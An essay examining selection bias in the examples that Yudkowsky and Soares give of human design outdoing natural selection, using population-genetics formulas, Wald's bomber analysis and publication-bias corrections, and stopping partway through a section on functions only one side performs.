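# Selection bias in the examples of design beating evolution

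## The claim that design beats evolution, and the examples behind it

Several writers on technology and artificial intelligence argue that engineers are far better than natural selection at producing things that work, and they usually support the claim with examples. Aircraft carry heavier loads than birds, transistors switch faster than neurons, and steel is stronger than flesh. Each comparison can be accurate, but the set can still mislead if the people who chose the examples, knowingly or not, picked cases where engineers did better. Statisticians call this error selection bias, where "selection" means the choosing of cases and is unrelated to natural selection.

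### Two ways of finding things that work

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants become common because their bearers leave more offspring. *Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009) divides it into two steps. In the first, variants arise by chance, through copying errors in DNA (mutations) and the reshuffling of existing variants. Whether a mutation would help the organism has no influence on whether it occurs. The second step does not depend on chance in the same way, because variants that help their bearers survive and breed tend to increase from one generation to the next. For example, if a mutation protects a bacterium from an antibiotic that kills its neighbours, most of the colony will soon carry the mutation, even though nobody needed to know what the antibiotic was or how the protection worked.

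Deliberate design means making something by planning it, as human engineers do, with or without the help of machines. The French biologist François Jacob contrasted this with natural selection in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). An engineer foresees the product and follows a plan, using materials and machines prepared for the task, and a good engineer's work comes close to the best that the technology of the time allows. Selection, if it must be compared with a person at all, is like a tinkerer who does not know what he is going to make and uses whatever is around, such as string, bits of wood or old cardboard. Jacob also thought that selection does more than remove harmful mutations. In his view, it combines mutations into coherent patterns over millions of generations and produces new organs and new species.

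Comparing the products of design and evolution requires a job that both products do. A function here means a task that can be stated without saying how to do it, such as carrying a load through the air. A goose and a cargo plane both do this, though they share almost no parts. "Flapping a pair of wings" would not count as a function because it specifies the method.

### The mechanism

People defend the claim that design beats evolution in two ways. They reason from how evolution works that selection must be slow and must miss many good designs, and they list examples of human products that have outdone living ones.

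A widely read statement of the first support is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), a blog post by an American writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky begins with a single helpful mutation and asks how long it needs to spread. Let *N* be the size of the population and *s* the advantage, so that bearers have on average 1 + *s* times as many children as non-bearers. The time until every member of the population carries the mutation, which geneticists call fixation, is then roughly

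Generations to fixation = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, the logarithm is about 11.5. Doubling it and dividing by 0.03 gives 768 generations.

The formula follows from compound growth. While the mutation is rare, the number of bearers grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation, so it takes about ln(*N*)/*s* generations to get from one bearer to half the population. Replacing the remaining non-bearers takes about as long again, which accounts for the 2. The time therefore depends much more on the size of the advantage than on the size of the population. Raising the population from 100,000 to 500,000 only lengthens the spread to 875 generations, while a 1% advantage in a population of a million, Yudkowsky's estimate for humans in hunter-gatherer times, needs 2,763 generations.

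At 25 years per generation, 768 generations take about 19,000 years, but bacteria that divide every half hour go through that many in sixteen days.

Population geneticists still use the formula. *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) gives the same expression for a new variant that spreads from a single copy in a population whose members carry one set of chromosomes. For species with two sets, such as fruit flies, it gives a slightly different formula. With an advantage of 0.2% and a population of five million, that formula yields about 19,800 generations, while Yudkowsky's version yields about 15,400. Roberts and Josephs (2026) add in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks* that changes in population size, mating habits and the way a gene's two copies interact complicate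 the relation. The formula is best read as a rule of thumb that gives the right order of magnitude.

All of this assumes that the mutation spreads in the first place, and most helpful mutations do not. A new one starts in a single organism, which may die young or leave no offspring for reasons unrelated to the gene. The chance of escaping such accidents is

Probability of fixation = 2*s*

which gives 6% for a 3% advantage. Yudkowsky takes this rule from a 1927 paper by the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. It holds for a small advantage in a large population of constant size, and *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, a mathematical paper on its wider use, includes a correction for species in which the number of offspring varies a lot between individuals. The greater that variation, the lower the chance.

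A mutation that dies out can occur again, but the wait may be long. Yudkowsky estimates the wait at about a hundred generations in a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters per generation. The mutation then has a 6% chance of taking hold, as before. On those figures, it would need about seventeen attempts, or some 1,700 generations, to take hold, which is longer than the 921 generations it then needs to spread through the population.

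Selection also cannot favor a variant for a use it might have in the future, because a variant becomes common only through the offspring its bearers leave now. It can seldom make several dependent changes at once, because each arises separately by chance, and a change that helps only in combination with the others brings no benefit until the others are already common.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second limit with a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that also carry gene A. If 1% of the population has A, B gives an average advantage of 0.05% and has a 0.1% chance of fixation. Once everyone has A, that chance rises to 10%. A mechanism with many interlocking parts must therefore evolve in steps, each useful when it appears. Yudkowsky estimates that a new complex adaptation takes millions of years.

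Beneficial mutations sometimes spread together. Stephan models two that are spreading at the same time, so that the reshuffling of chromosomes brings them together in one organism and they continue to spread as a pair. This is harder when the first change is harmful by itself. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, a 2026 paper, describes such pairs as extremely rare in populations where mutations become universal one at a time, and much easier in populations that hold many variants at once. These double mutations do occur, including in cancers and microbes.

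Yudkowsky contrasts this with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People can make a part to work with others that do not exist yet, change several things together, learn from a single test and decide which improvements are worth trying. They also copy each other, as when a programmer posts code online for anyone to use, whereas a new venom in snakes does not help foxes or lions. Yudkowsky admits not knowing how the brain does any of this, and bases the comparison on what people can be observed to do.

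### The two lists

The mechanism explains why one might expect design to beat evolution. As evidence that it has, the same post lists human achievements that in Yudkowsky's view far surpass biology: wheels, steel, guns, knives, pointy sticks, rockets, transistors and nuclear power plants. The list includes no measurements, and the only figure is for the wheel. Yudkowsky reports that evolution has produced a freely rotating one just three times. All three are microscopic. One is part of ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, and another drives the flagellum, the whip-like tail with which many bacteria swim.

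Yudkowsky also concedes that some products of evolution are impressive even beside the best human technology. His only example in the post is that nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. He argues that the balance is shifting toward human technology: "With every passing decade, that balance tips further." He writes that people have been accumulating knowledge in earnest for about four hundred years and have only begun. He advises human designers not to look to natural selection for lessons in design.

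Eighteen years later, Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that machines more intelligent than people would destroy humanity. The second list is in the book's online supplement, on MIRI's page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* (2025), mostly under the heading "Outdoing Biology".

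Yudkowsky and Soares open that part by asking why flesh is not as strong as steel. Both are made of atoms, and the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond are strong too, so they ask why no animal has diamond mail in its skin or iron plates on its hide. They grant that iron plates in particular may be a bad idea for some local reason, but ask why nothing similar has appeared. They then make four comparisons.

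The first two examples concern height and hardness. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why, after billions of years of evolution, redwoods are not at least half as tall as the tallest buildings, and why the toughest animals do not have skin at least half as hard as the hardest materials anyone has observed. The other two examples come slightly later and involve larger ratios. Aircraft can carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest birds. Transistors switch tens of millions of times as fast as even the quickest neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares call both birds and neurons "wonders of engineering" while making these comparisons.

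The supplement's explanation for these gaps repeats much of the 2007 mechanism and adds to it. Selection can push only so hard, and needs hundreds of generations to make one mutation universal. Every new feature starts as an error in an existing design, so designs far from anything alive today are hard to reach. Changes that must come together are harder still: if a useful combination needs five genes and a tenth of the population carries each, only one organism in 100,000 has all five. (One figure went astray in the retelling. The supplement gives 2,763 generations for a population of a million directly after introducing a 3% advantage, but the number belongs to the 1% case.)

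Yudkowsky and Soares also describe two examples of poor design in animals. In the vertebrate eye, the nerves lie in front of the light-detecting cells and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot, whereas in the octopus eye they run behind the cells. In the giraffe, the nerve to the larynx runs down the whole neck, loops round the main artery near the heart and climbs back up, a route of about fifteen feet. Signals take ten to twenty times longer than they would on a direct path. The route is inherited from fish, in which the corresponding nerve ran straight to the gills, and no series of individually useful steps has since produced a shorter one. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that noticing a bad design does not enable anyone to build a better giraffe.

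Yudkowsky and Soares infer more from their list than Yudkowsky did in 2007. They take the gaps to show that living things are far from the limits of physics, so biology sets a minimum for what technology can achieve. Humans have passed that minimum in many places within a very short time, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the pattern to hold more strongly once machines design better than people and do the same thinking hundreds of thousands of times faster. They cite this as a reason to believe that engineered molecular-scale devices could go far beyond what cells do. The examples are therefore used in two arguments, one about what human engineers have already done and one about what future machine designers could do.

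### Two ways a list can mislead

Cherry-picking means choosing examples because they support the conclusion, whether or not the person choosing is aware of it. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to show that her shop is cheaper than the one across the road. Her sign compares the prices of bread, eggs and soap, which she sells for less, and leaves out milk, meat, coffee and everything else she sells for more. Every price on the sign is correct, but a customer who wants to know which shop is cheaper for a week's groceries learns almost nothing from it. The shopkeeper need not be dishonest, because she may just remember best the prices she is proud of.

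Survivorship bias is the error that comes from looking only at cases that got through a filter, such as inventions that worked. Investment funds are a well-documented example, because companies close or merge the funds that do badly. The 568 American stock funds that existed in 1986 returned 13.4% on average that year. When the research firm Lipper recalculated the 1986 average in 1996, using only the funds that were still running, it got 14.7%, as CBS News reports in *How the mutual fund graveyard can hurt investors*. The average rose because 24% of the funds had disappeared over the ten years and were left out of the second calculation.

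The size of the error can depend on how long selection has been going on. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, studied American stock funds from 1962 to 1995 and found that the funds that disappeared had performed about 4% a year worse than the survivors. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about one percentage point in samples longer than fifteen years.

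The two errors can occur separately. An investor who averages every fund on the market today has not chosen selectively, but the average is still too high because the failed funds are no longer on the market. A shopkeeper who knows all her prices can still leave some off the sign. A check on a list of inventions and organisms therefore has to cover both how the author chose among the known cases and which cases were already missing from the record.

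## Checking whether a list was selected by its outcome

A reader usually cannot see how a writer chose a list of examples of design beating evolution, but can still test whether they were selected by outcome. The test has four steps and works equally well on a list compiled to show that evolution beats design.

1. Write down which claim the list should support.
2. For each entry, ask whether the writer would have included it if the machine had lost.
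3. Ask who chose the measure, and whether they chose it before or after seeing who leads on it.
4. Ask what the writer left out.

The second step is to check for selection on the outcome, which means including a case in a sample because of the result the sample is meant to test.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Design beats evolution" can mean at least four things. The weakest is a possibility claim, that engineers can build something that outperforms every organism at at least one function. A frequency claim is that they have done so for most functions. A margin claim is that machines lead by a large factor where they lead. A speed claim is that engineers take the lead in years or centuries, while evolution took millions of years.

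Any of these claims can be true without the others. Machines could lead a thousandfold in only a tenth of functions, or by a few percent in almost all of them. The claims also need different evidence. One sound comparison proves a possibility claim. A frequency claim requires a count of the functions in which machines trail, a margin claim requires the ordinary wins as well as the spectacular ones, and a speed claim requires data on projects that took centuries or never finished.

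The two standard lists mix different kinds of claims. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky grants that biology still leads in some ways and technology in others, which is a possibility claim about both. His remark that the balance tips further every decade is a claim about frequency and speed. On the MIRI page, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "in many cases, human technology has already surpassed biology". This is hard to test because a hundred wins would count as "many" whether there were two hundred functions or ten thousand. They also write that organisms are nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength, which is a margin claim about living things in general.

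### Wald's bombers

The best-known example of selection on the outcome comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers saw that returning bombers had most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and planned to add armor there. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to armor the engines instead, because planes hit in the engines had not come back.

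The documents support only part of this. The main evidence, according to Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, is a set of eight technical memoranda, in which Wald never recommends what the military should do. Casselman, a mathematician, first thought there was very little evidence for the story's best parts, but softened that view in a postscript. W. Allen Wallis, another member of the group, had written that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald had worked from the opposite premise. The reasoning in the story is therefore genuine, but neither Wald nor Wallis mentions any advice to armor the engines. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traces the picture that usually goes with the story, a plane covered in red dots, to a web designer who put fictitious dots on an aircraft outline around 2005.

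Wald's memoranda date from about 1943 and first appeared publicly in 1980, when the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute, reprinted them. According to CNA (1980), analysts also used his method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

The method is more instructive than the legend. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, gives a made-up example in which 400 bombers fly a mission and 359 return, carrying 202 hits between them. The engines make up 26.9% of each plane's surface but have only 19.3% of the hits. The fuselage makes up 34.6% of the surface and has 38.6% of the hits. From the number of planes that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, Wald first estimates that a plane survives an average hit with probability 0.85. The chance of surviving a hit on a particular part is then

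Survival chance = (share of observed hits / share of surface) × 0.85

which gives 0.61 for the engines and 0.95 for the fuselage. A hit on an engine therefore brings the plane down 39% of the time, and a hit on the fuselage 5% of the time.

The calculation works only because Wald assumes that bullets strike each part of a plane in proportion to its area. He shows that data from returning planes alone cannot be used to work out both where bullets land and how deadly they are. If every hole on the returning planes is in one area, the enemy may never have hit the other area, or every plane hit there may have gone down. Wald's solution was to find out where bullets land separately, for example by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they strike.

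Where Wald had no firm outside information, he calculated limits on the chance of survival. In another made-up example, he assumes only that each further hit cuts the chance of surviving the next one by between 10% and 20%. A plane's chance of surviving its first hit is then between 0.84 and 0.97. In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) sees this as an early case of what economists now call partial identification, which means reporting every answer that fits the data and the assumptions instead of picking one.

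A list of design victories has the same gap. Its entries are like the planes that returned, and the functions that never occurred to the writer are like the planes that went down. Readers can't tell from the entries alone how often machines lead, because the list could be full of wins either because machines usually lead or because the writer forgot the cases where they lose.

### Choosing countries by their growth

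Scholars also select on the outcome deliberately, when they study only successes to explain success. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, looks at research on why some poor countries grew so fast. Researchers usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers and unions while their economies grew, and many researchers concluded that controlling labor helps growth.

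Geddes, a political scientist, scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how much they repressed labor, and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Across this wider sample, repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones. The five famous cases could not have shown this, because they left out the countries that repressed labor and stayed poor.

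In her next, subtler comparison, suppose a researcher picks only East Asian countries, without thinking about growth. Repression now appears to explain 56% of the variation. But East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so selecting by region nearly amounted to selecting by growth. A writer who lists famous inventions can make the same mistake without thinking about who wins, because an invention often becomes famous for doing something that nothing before it could do. The second step of the test should therefore cover both the entries and the pool from which the writer drew them.

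Geddes thinks such studies can show in detail how something came about and suggest explanations, but cannot test them.

### Correcting for the losses a writer forgets

The error is easy to correct if we know how selective the writer was. Suppose machines lead in 40 of 100 functions, and a writer recalls each machine win with probability 0.5 and each loss with probability 0.05. On average, the list will contain 20 wins and 3 losses. Although every entry is accurate, machines win 87% of the comparisons on the list, compared with 40% of all the functions.

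The correction uses odds, which here means the number of wins divided by the number of losses. The odds on the list are 20 to 3, or about 6.7. The recall ratio, the chance of recalling a win divided by the chance of recalling a loss, is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. Since the writer's memory has multiplied the odds by ten, dividing by ten restores them:

True odds = listed odds / recall ratio = 6.7 / 10 = 0.67

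Odds of 0.67 mean two wins for every three losses, a 40% win rate. The bias depends only on the ratio between the share of wins and the share of losses a writer recalls, so a writer who recalled 5% of wins and 0.5% of losses would produce a list a tenth as long with the same bias.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the ratio. The second column uses the imaginary list of 20 wins and 3 losses. The third uses Yudkowsky's 2007 list of eight human achievements and one concession, the self-replicating butterfly.

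| Recall ratio | True share of machine wins, 20 to 3 | True share of machine wins, 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 87% | 89% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% |
| 10 | 40% | 44% |
| 30 | 18% | 21% |

The same list could arise whether machines usually win or usually lose. Chance adds further uncertainty because the number of losses is so small. If the imaginary writer had happened to recall one loss instead of three, the corrected share at a ratio of ten would be 67%, and with six losses it would be 25%.

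Ratios of 3 and 30 are plausible, because researchers have measured similar ones in scientific publishing. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) uses replication attempts to estimate that, in one group of studies, statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, findings of a significant loss of jobs were about 3 times more likely to be published. A person listing inventions from memory may be more or less selective than a journal.

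Antidepressant trials illustrate the correction when a complete list exists. Drug companies must register the trials they intend to submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, so its files include trials that never appeared in a journal. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* covers 105 of them. The FDA judged 53 to be positive. Journals published 52 of those, but only 25 of the other 52, which were negative or questionable, so positive trials were about twice as likely to be published. This difference alone would have raised the share of positive results from 50% in the full list to 68% in journals.

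The published articles made the results look even better. In ten of the 25 negative trials, the article dropped unfavorable outcomes or changed the main outcome, making the trial appear positive. Five more had abstracts concluding that the drug worked. A reader of only the published conclusions would have counted 67 successes in 77 trials, or 87%. Choosing the measure after seeing the result inflated the success rate about as much as leaving trials out, so the test covers both.

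### Why the margins grow too

Selection also inflates the size of the wins, because a large win is easier to remember and makes a better example. Suppose machines lead by a factor of 2 in 20 of their 40 functions, by 10 in 15, and by 10,000 in 5. The writer recalls 6 of the small wins, 9 of the middling ones and all 5 of the largest, again 20 in all.

The largest of such factors would dominate an ordinary average, so it is better to average the orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten. This gives a typical margin of about 11 across all 40 wins and about 35 across the 20 that the writer recalls. A writer with room for only the five best examples would report 10,000.

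None of these averages includes the functions where organisms do better. If organisms lead by a factor of 10 in each of the other 60 functions, the average over all 100 is about 0.65, which puts machines slightly behind.

Published antidepressant trials also exaggerated the drugs' effects, though by less. According to *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*, a review of psychiatric research, the published trials of older drugs overstated their effect by 32%. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks the same data down by drug. When researchers used the FDA's files, the effect of every drug shrank by between 10% and 41%.

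### The test applied to the two lists

Rockets and nuclear power plants, both on the 2007 list, have no living rivals. No organism travels into orbit, for example, so a rocket could not have lost. These entries are good evidence that engineers can produce abilities that have not evolved, but a tally should count them as wins only if it also counts functions that only organisms perform as losses. Guns, knives and pointy sticks all serve roughly one function, piercing an animal's body, so a tally that lists them separately counts that function three times. The pointy stick is also partly a product of evolution, since its wood came from a tree.

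The wheel is a method and not a function, so counting it as a point for design leaves out what wheels are for. The blogger bhauth disputes the entry in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a reply to an online comment in which Yudkowsky made much the same case about wheels, bone and diamond. bhauth argues that an animal could not grow a large wheel, because blood vessels cannot keep turning with it, and that rolling beats walking only on smooth ground. Neither problem arises at the scale of molecules, where rotation is more common than a count of three suggests. The enzymes that unwind DNA can rotate, as can several others that process or repair it.

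Yudkowsky and Soares respond to both objections in a footnote to the MIRI page. They agree that molecular wheels avoid the problem with blood vessels, but reply that wheels would have other uses in bodies besides replacing feet, and that some of the most agile robots have wheels on the ends of their legs. The robots are a good example because they also climb over rocks and snow, but they show that wheeled legs work well for a robot, whose wheels don't need a blood supply. The entry is strong evidence about how easily engineers can build wheels, but weak evidence about whether machines cross rough ground better than animals.

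Whether steel beats a biological material depends on the measure. bhauth writes that spider silk can have higher tensile strength (resistance to being pulled apart) than steel of the same volume, and that the structural elements of wood can beat steel of the same mass. This reply needs the same scrutiny as the list, since bhauth compares silk by volume and wood by mass, and chose both materials because they do well against steel.

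The question about animal skin and the hardest known materials also makes an odd comparison. Diamond forms underground without engineers, so its being harder than skin doesn't show that a designer beat evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the lack of diamond in animals by the limits of natural selection as a search process. bhauth explains it by chemistry. Growing diamond requires highly reactive substances that form only under extreme conditions, which a cell cannot contain, whereas the calcium and phosphate in bone dissolve in water and can be carried by proteins. If bhauth is right, even a designer restricted to enzymes would struggle to make diamond bones. Such bones might not be stronger either, since the diamond films that bhauth cites are weaker than carbon fiber. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in another footnote that diamond is more fragile than iron.

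The comparisons of aircraft with birds and transistors with neurons are accurate, but they measure cargo weight, speed and switching rate, which engineers have spent decades improving. Neither comparison would probably be on the page if the machine had lost. The page's comparisons of redwoods with buildings, animal skin with hard materials, birds with aircraft and neurons with transistors all favor the human or nonliving side, but four wins out of four is weak evidence that design usually wins. If the imaginary writer with a recall ratio of ten picked four comparisons at random from the 23 on the list, all four would be machine wins 55% of the time, even though machines lead in only 40% of functions.

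The MIRI page also includes cases where organisms beat machines, but it uses them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares describe algae as solar-powered factories a micron wide that can double their numbers in less than a day, which no human factory can do. They describe ribosomes, the parts of the cell that build proteins, as general-purpose assembly lines. They call such cases an "existence proof" that extraordinary machines are possible. This is sound reasoning about what physics allows, but it counts machines' losses as well as their wins in favor of design, which is a problem for a reader who wants to know how often design wins.

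The page also counts a machine that nobody has built as a win for design. In 1998 Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, designed an artificial blood cell that would hold oxygen at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure and deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the body's tissues as a red blood cell of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the exact design might well fail. Such a calculation can suggest how far biology is from a physical limit, but the design, unlike a red blood cell, has never had to work inside a body.

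### What a biased list can still support

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good defense against much of this criticism. Showing that something is possible takes only one case, and the right way to find one is to look for successes. As they put it, a thousand failed approaches do not matter if one works, and the many hopeless aircraft designs of the seventeenth century and earlier did not make airplanes impossible. Nobody has to survey every function to show that machines can carry cargo through the air better than organisms can.

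They can also point out that the argument from mechanism does not depend on the list. The calculations of how slowly mutations spread would still stand without any of the examples. The examples would then only illustrate a conclusion that has independent support, and a writer can choose illustrations for their vividness.

The possibility defense fully succeeds for the functions on the list, but it does not extend to others. An airplane is no evidence that engineers can build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly. The butterfly shows that physics allows such a machine, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that engineers may be unable to build something that is physically possible. They therefore appeal to history, arguing that when a task is concrete, physics permits it and any method will do, people who said it would never happen have tended to be wrong. This is a claim about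 frequency, so it also needs to be checked for selection by outcome. People remember predictions that something will never happen when they fail, but pay little attention to those that have held so far, which nobody can yet declare right.

The mechanism argument gives good reason to expect flaws in organisms, but it does not predict how often engineers will do better. Selection was equally slow and blind in producing the butterfly, which people cannot match, and the redwood, which they can easily out-build. Geddes found the same pattern with labor repression, which was as common in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones and so could not by itself explain the difference in growth. Predicting how often engineers will do better would also require an account of what limits human designers, which the argument from population genetics does not include.

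A biased list therefore gives almost no support to a frequency claim unless someone can estimate the recall ratio. It can still support a margin claim about a particular example. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, whatever the reason for choosing that example, but it would be a mistake to treat a margin anywhere near that size as typical.

Claims about speed also depend on the start and end dates chosen. Geddes gives an example from the economist Albert Hirschman, who studied inflation in Chile up to 1961. Inflation was 33% in 1959, 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, and Hirschman suggested that it would come under control as rival groups learned that their struggle was futile. Figures up to 1972 show no sign that they had learned this, and his study happened to end after two unusually low years.

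The 2007 list has a similar problem with its start date. Yudkowsky dates the serious accumulation of human knowledge to about four hundred years ago, but wheels, knives and pointy sticks are all much older. People were sharpening sticks more than a hundred thousand years ago, so counting from the oldest entry gives a period hundreds of times longer. That is still short beside the roughly 800 million years that Yudkowsky and Soares give for animals and other organisms with specialized cells. Design was therefore faster for the things that people did manage to build, but by a smaller margin than four centuries would suggest.

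## Drawing up the list of functions before knowing who wins

Nobody needs to estimate a writer's recall ratio if the list of functions is complete before anyone compares performances. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame. The FDA's register served as one for the antidepressant trials, because companies had to register a trial before they could know its result. No register of functions exists, so a researcher has to write one, and can still bias it toward machines or organisms by choosing which functions to include.

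### AI Impacts' 32 functions

The closest thing to a ready-made list of functions is in AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), a project plan from a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. The group hoped that the way engineers had caught up with evolution on other problems would help predict how machine intelligence will compare with evolved intelligence. Its rule was to collect problems that engineers and evolution would both solve better if they could. A function qualifies regardless of which is ahead, which removes the main fault of a list of famous victories. The table sorts the group's 32 candidates by kind and gives their places in the original order.

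| Kind | Functions and their places on the list |
|---|---|
| Movement | flying (1), hovering (2), swimming (3), running (4), traveling far (5), traveling fast (6), jumping (7), balancing (8) |
| Force and materials | height of structure (9), piercing (10), compressing (11), striking (12), tensile strength (13), adhesiveness (26), lifting heavy things (27), moving a joint (28), elasticity (29) |
| Organs | pumping blood (14), breathing (15), liver function (16) |
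| Light and sound | detecting, recording and producing light (17–19), and the same for sound (20–22) |
| Heat, chemistry and energy | heat insulation (23), finding out what a substance contains (24), detecting chemicals in air (25), toxicity (30), getting energy from sunlight (31), storing energy (32) |

The rule determines whether a candidate qualifies, but the plan has no procedure for finding candidates. Nothing on the list involves navigating, computing, learning, growing, healing or self-copying. Leaving out thought was reasonable in a project that aimed to predict machine intelligence from other cases, but a count of how often design wins would need to include all of these functions.

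For each function, AI Impacts planned to find the best machine and the best organism, with figures on how machines had improved over time. It then had five questions:

1. How long did engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, and then to match, double and triple it?
2. What did their progress look like around the time they drew level?
3. How efficient were the first machines to draw level, per unit of energy or mass, compared with evolution's best?
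4. How much longer did engineers need to find a more efficient machine?
5. How similar in design were the first equally good machines to evolution's best solutions?

Questions 2 to 5 cannot be answered for a function on which engineers still trail evolution. Suppose engineers matched evolution on 20 functions after an average of 50 years, and still trail on the other 12 after 100 years of work. A researcher who reported only the 50-year average would be selecting on the outcome, even with a fair list, because that average leaves out the other 12. Recording "not yet, after 100 years" for those functions avoids this.

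Nearly seven years after publishing the plan, AI Impacts still describes the project as in progress and without results. The group did finish the part on flight. Its wiki has thirteen pages under the comparison of evolution and engineering, all about flight. Ten cover aircraft, from the Wright Flyer to the Boeing 747, one covers the monarch butterfly, one covers the wandering albatross, and one compares the energy efficiency of evolved and engineered flight. The listing on AI Impacts' main website also has flight pages, along with the unfinished plan.

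The function that AI Impacts completed is one that advocates of design were already using. The group may have started with it because it had the best data, but stopping after the most famous entry has much the same effect as choosing only that entry. A researcher can guard against this by working through the list in random order, so that the finished part is still a random sample if the money runs out.

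### A catalogue of organisms and a catalogue of products

Biomimicry is the practice of copying nature's solutions in engineering. *The Biomimicry Taxonomy* (2021), from the nonprofit Biomimicry Institute, sorts what organisms do into eight groups, 30 sub-groups and more than 160 functions. For example, the Namib desert beetle collects water from the air on its bumpy wing covers. The institute files this under getting resources, then capturing resources, then capturing liquids. The taxonomy also includes navigating, computing, learning and self-replicating, all of which AI Impacts left out.

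Design researchers have a standard vocabulary, called the functional basis, for what the parts of a product do. Stone and Wood, in *Development of a Functional Basis for Design* (1999), meant it to cover all of mechanical design. Wood, Stone and colleagues, in *A Functional Basis for Engineering Design* (2002), reconciled two such vocabularies, drawing on work at two American universities and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory. Each entry pairs a verb with something that flows through the product, such as a material or a form of energy. Designers mostly use a level of detail with 21 verbs, including store, guide, mix, convert and sense. For example, a hair dryer imports air, converts electricity into heat and guides the warm air out.

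Most of these entries are steps inside a machine rather than tasks anyone wants done for their own sake, so they are too small to compare. None of the 21 verbs means grow, heal or reproduce, because factories and repair shops do those jobs for products.

Each catalogue favours one side. Every function in the biological catalogue is performed by some organism, because the institute lists only what organisms do, but there may be no machine that performs it. Every function in the engineering catalogue has a machine but may have no organism. A researcher could draw equally from both and report a separate win rate for each. If machines led in 30% of the functions from the biological catalogue and 80% of those from the engineering one, reporting only the 55% average would hide how much the result depends on the catalogue. AI Impacts' rule, which keeps only shared problems, avoids both biases but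 drops whatever only one side can use.

Engineers and biologists also mean different things by "function". Yargan and Jansen (2024), in *Does biomimetics require a unified account of function?*, collect definitions from both fields. Engineers usually tie a function to what designers or users want, while some biologists tie it to the effects that caused a trait to spread. A nose can hold up spectacles, but it did not evolve to do so. Yargan and Jansen conclude that biomimetic research needs no single definition and should avoid the word where possible.

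Comparing design and evolution doesn't require a full theory of function, only a result that both produce. *The Challenges of Inferring Organic Function from Structure* (Niklas and Walker, 2021) gives the example of a snake's fang, a nettle's stinging hair and a hypodermic needle, which look very different but all inject a liquid under the skin.

### What Vincent's 12% measures

Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, compared biological and engineering solutions on a larger scale, using TRIZ, a Russian method for solving design problems. Its founder, Genrich Altshuller, studied some 3 million patents with his colleagues. He thought a good invention resolved a conflict, such as that between making a wall stronger and keeping it light, and he sorted the solutions into 40 "inventive principles".

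Forty principles were too many for a small team, so Vincent's group reduced them to six things that one can change to resolve a conflict: substance, structure, energy, space, time and information (Vincent 2007, *Is traditional engineering the right system with which to manipulate our world?*). The group's biological material covered 500 phenomena and 270 functions, according to Bai, Li and colleagues (2026, *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*).

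Vincent's group found that organisms and engineers solve the same types of problem but use similar methods only 12% of the time. At scales from a micrometer to a centimeter, engineers solved 70% of problems by changing something about energy, such as by heating a reaction to speed it up. Organisms did this no more than 5% of the time and relied mainly on information and structure.

The 12% measures how similar the methods are, not which side performs better. Two devices can work on different principles and perform equally well, or share a principle while one performs ten times better. Vincent's one claim about performance is that tiny holes in an insect's outer shell detect forces much more sensitively than an engineer's strain gauge. He chose that comparison as an illustration, and it was not used to calculate the 12%.

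The result is still useful to someone writing a frame, because if the two sides seldom use the same method, an entry that names a method will usually exclude one of them. Vincent's study does not itself use a fair sample of problems, since Altshuller worked from successful patents and a different choice of 500 phenomena might have given a different percentage. This matters little for the study's main use today, as a source of ideas, because such a source does not have to be representative. Bai and colleagues, for example, used its scheme to find ideas for a better floor scrubber.

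### Functions that only one side performs

In *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (2003), the biologist Vogel lists human devices that organisms never or hardly ever have, including wheels on axles, metal parts, woven cloth, thread spun from short fibers, balloons and heat engines. Counting these examples alone would give design six wins and no losses.

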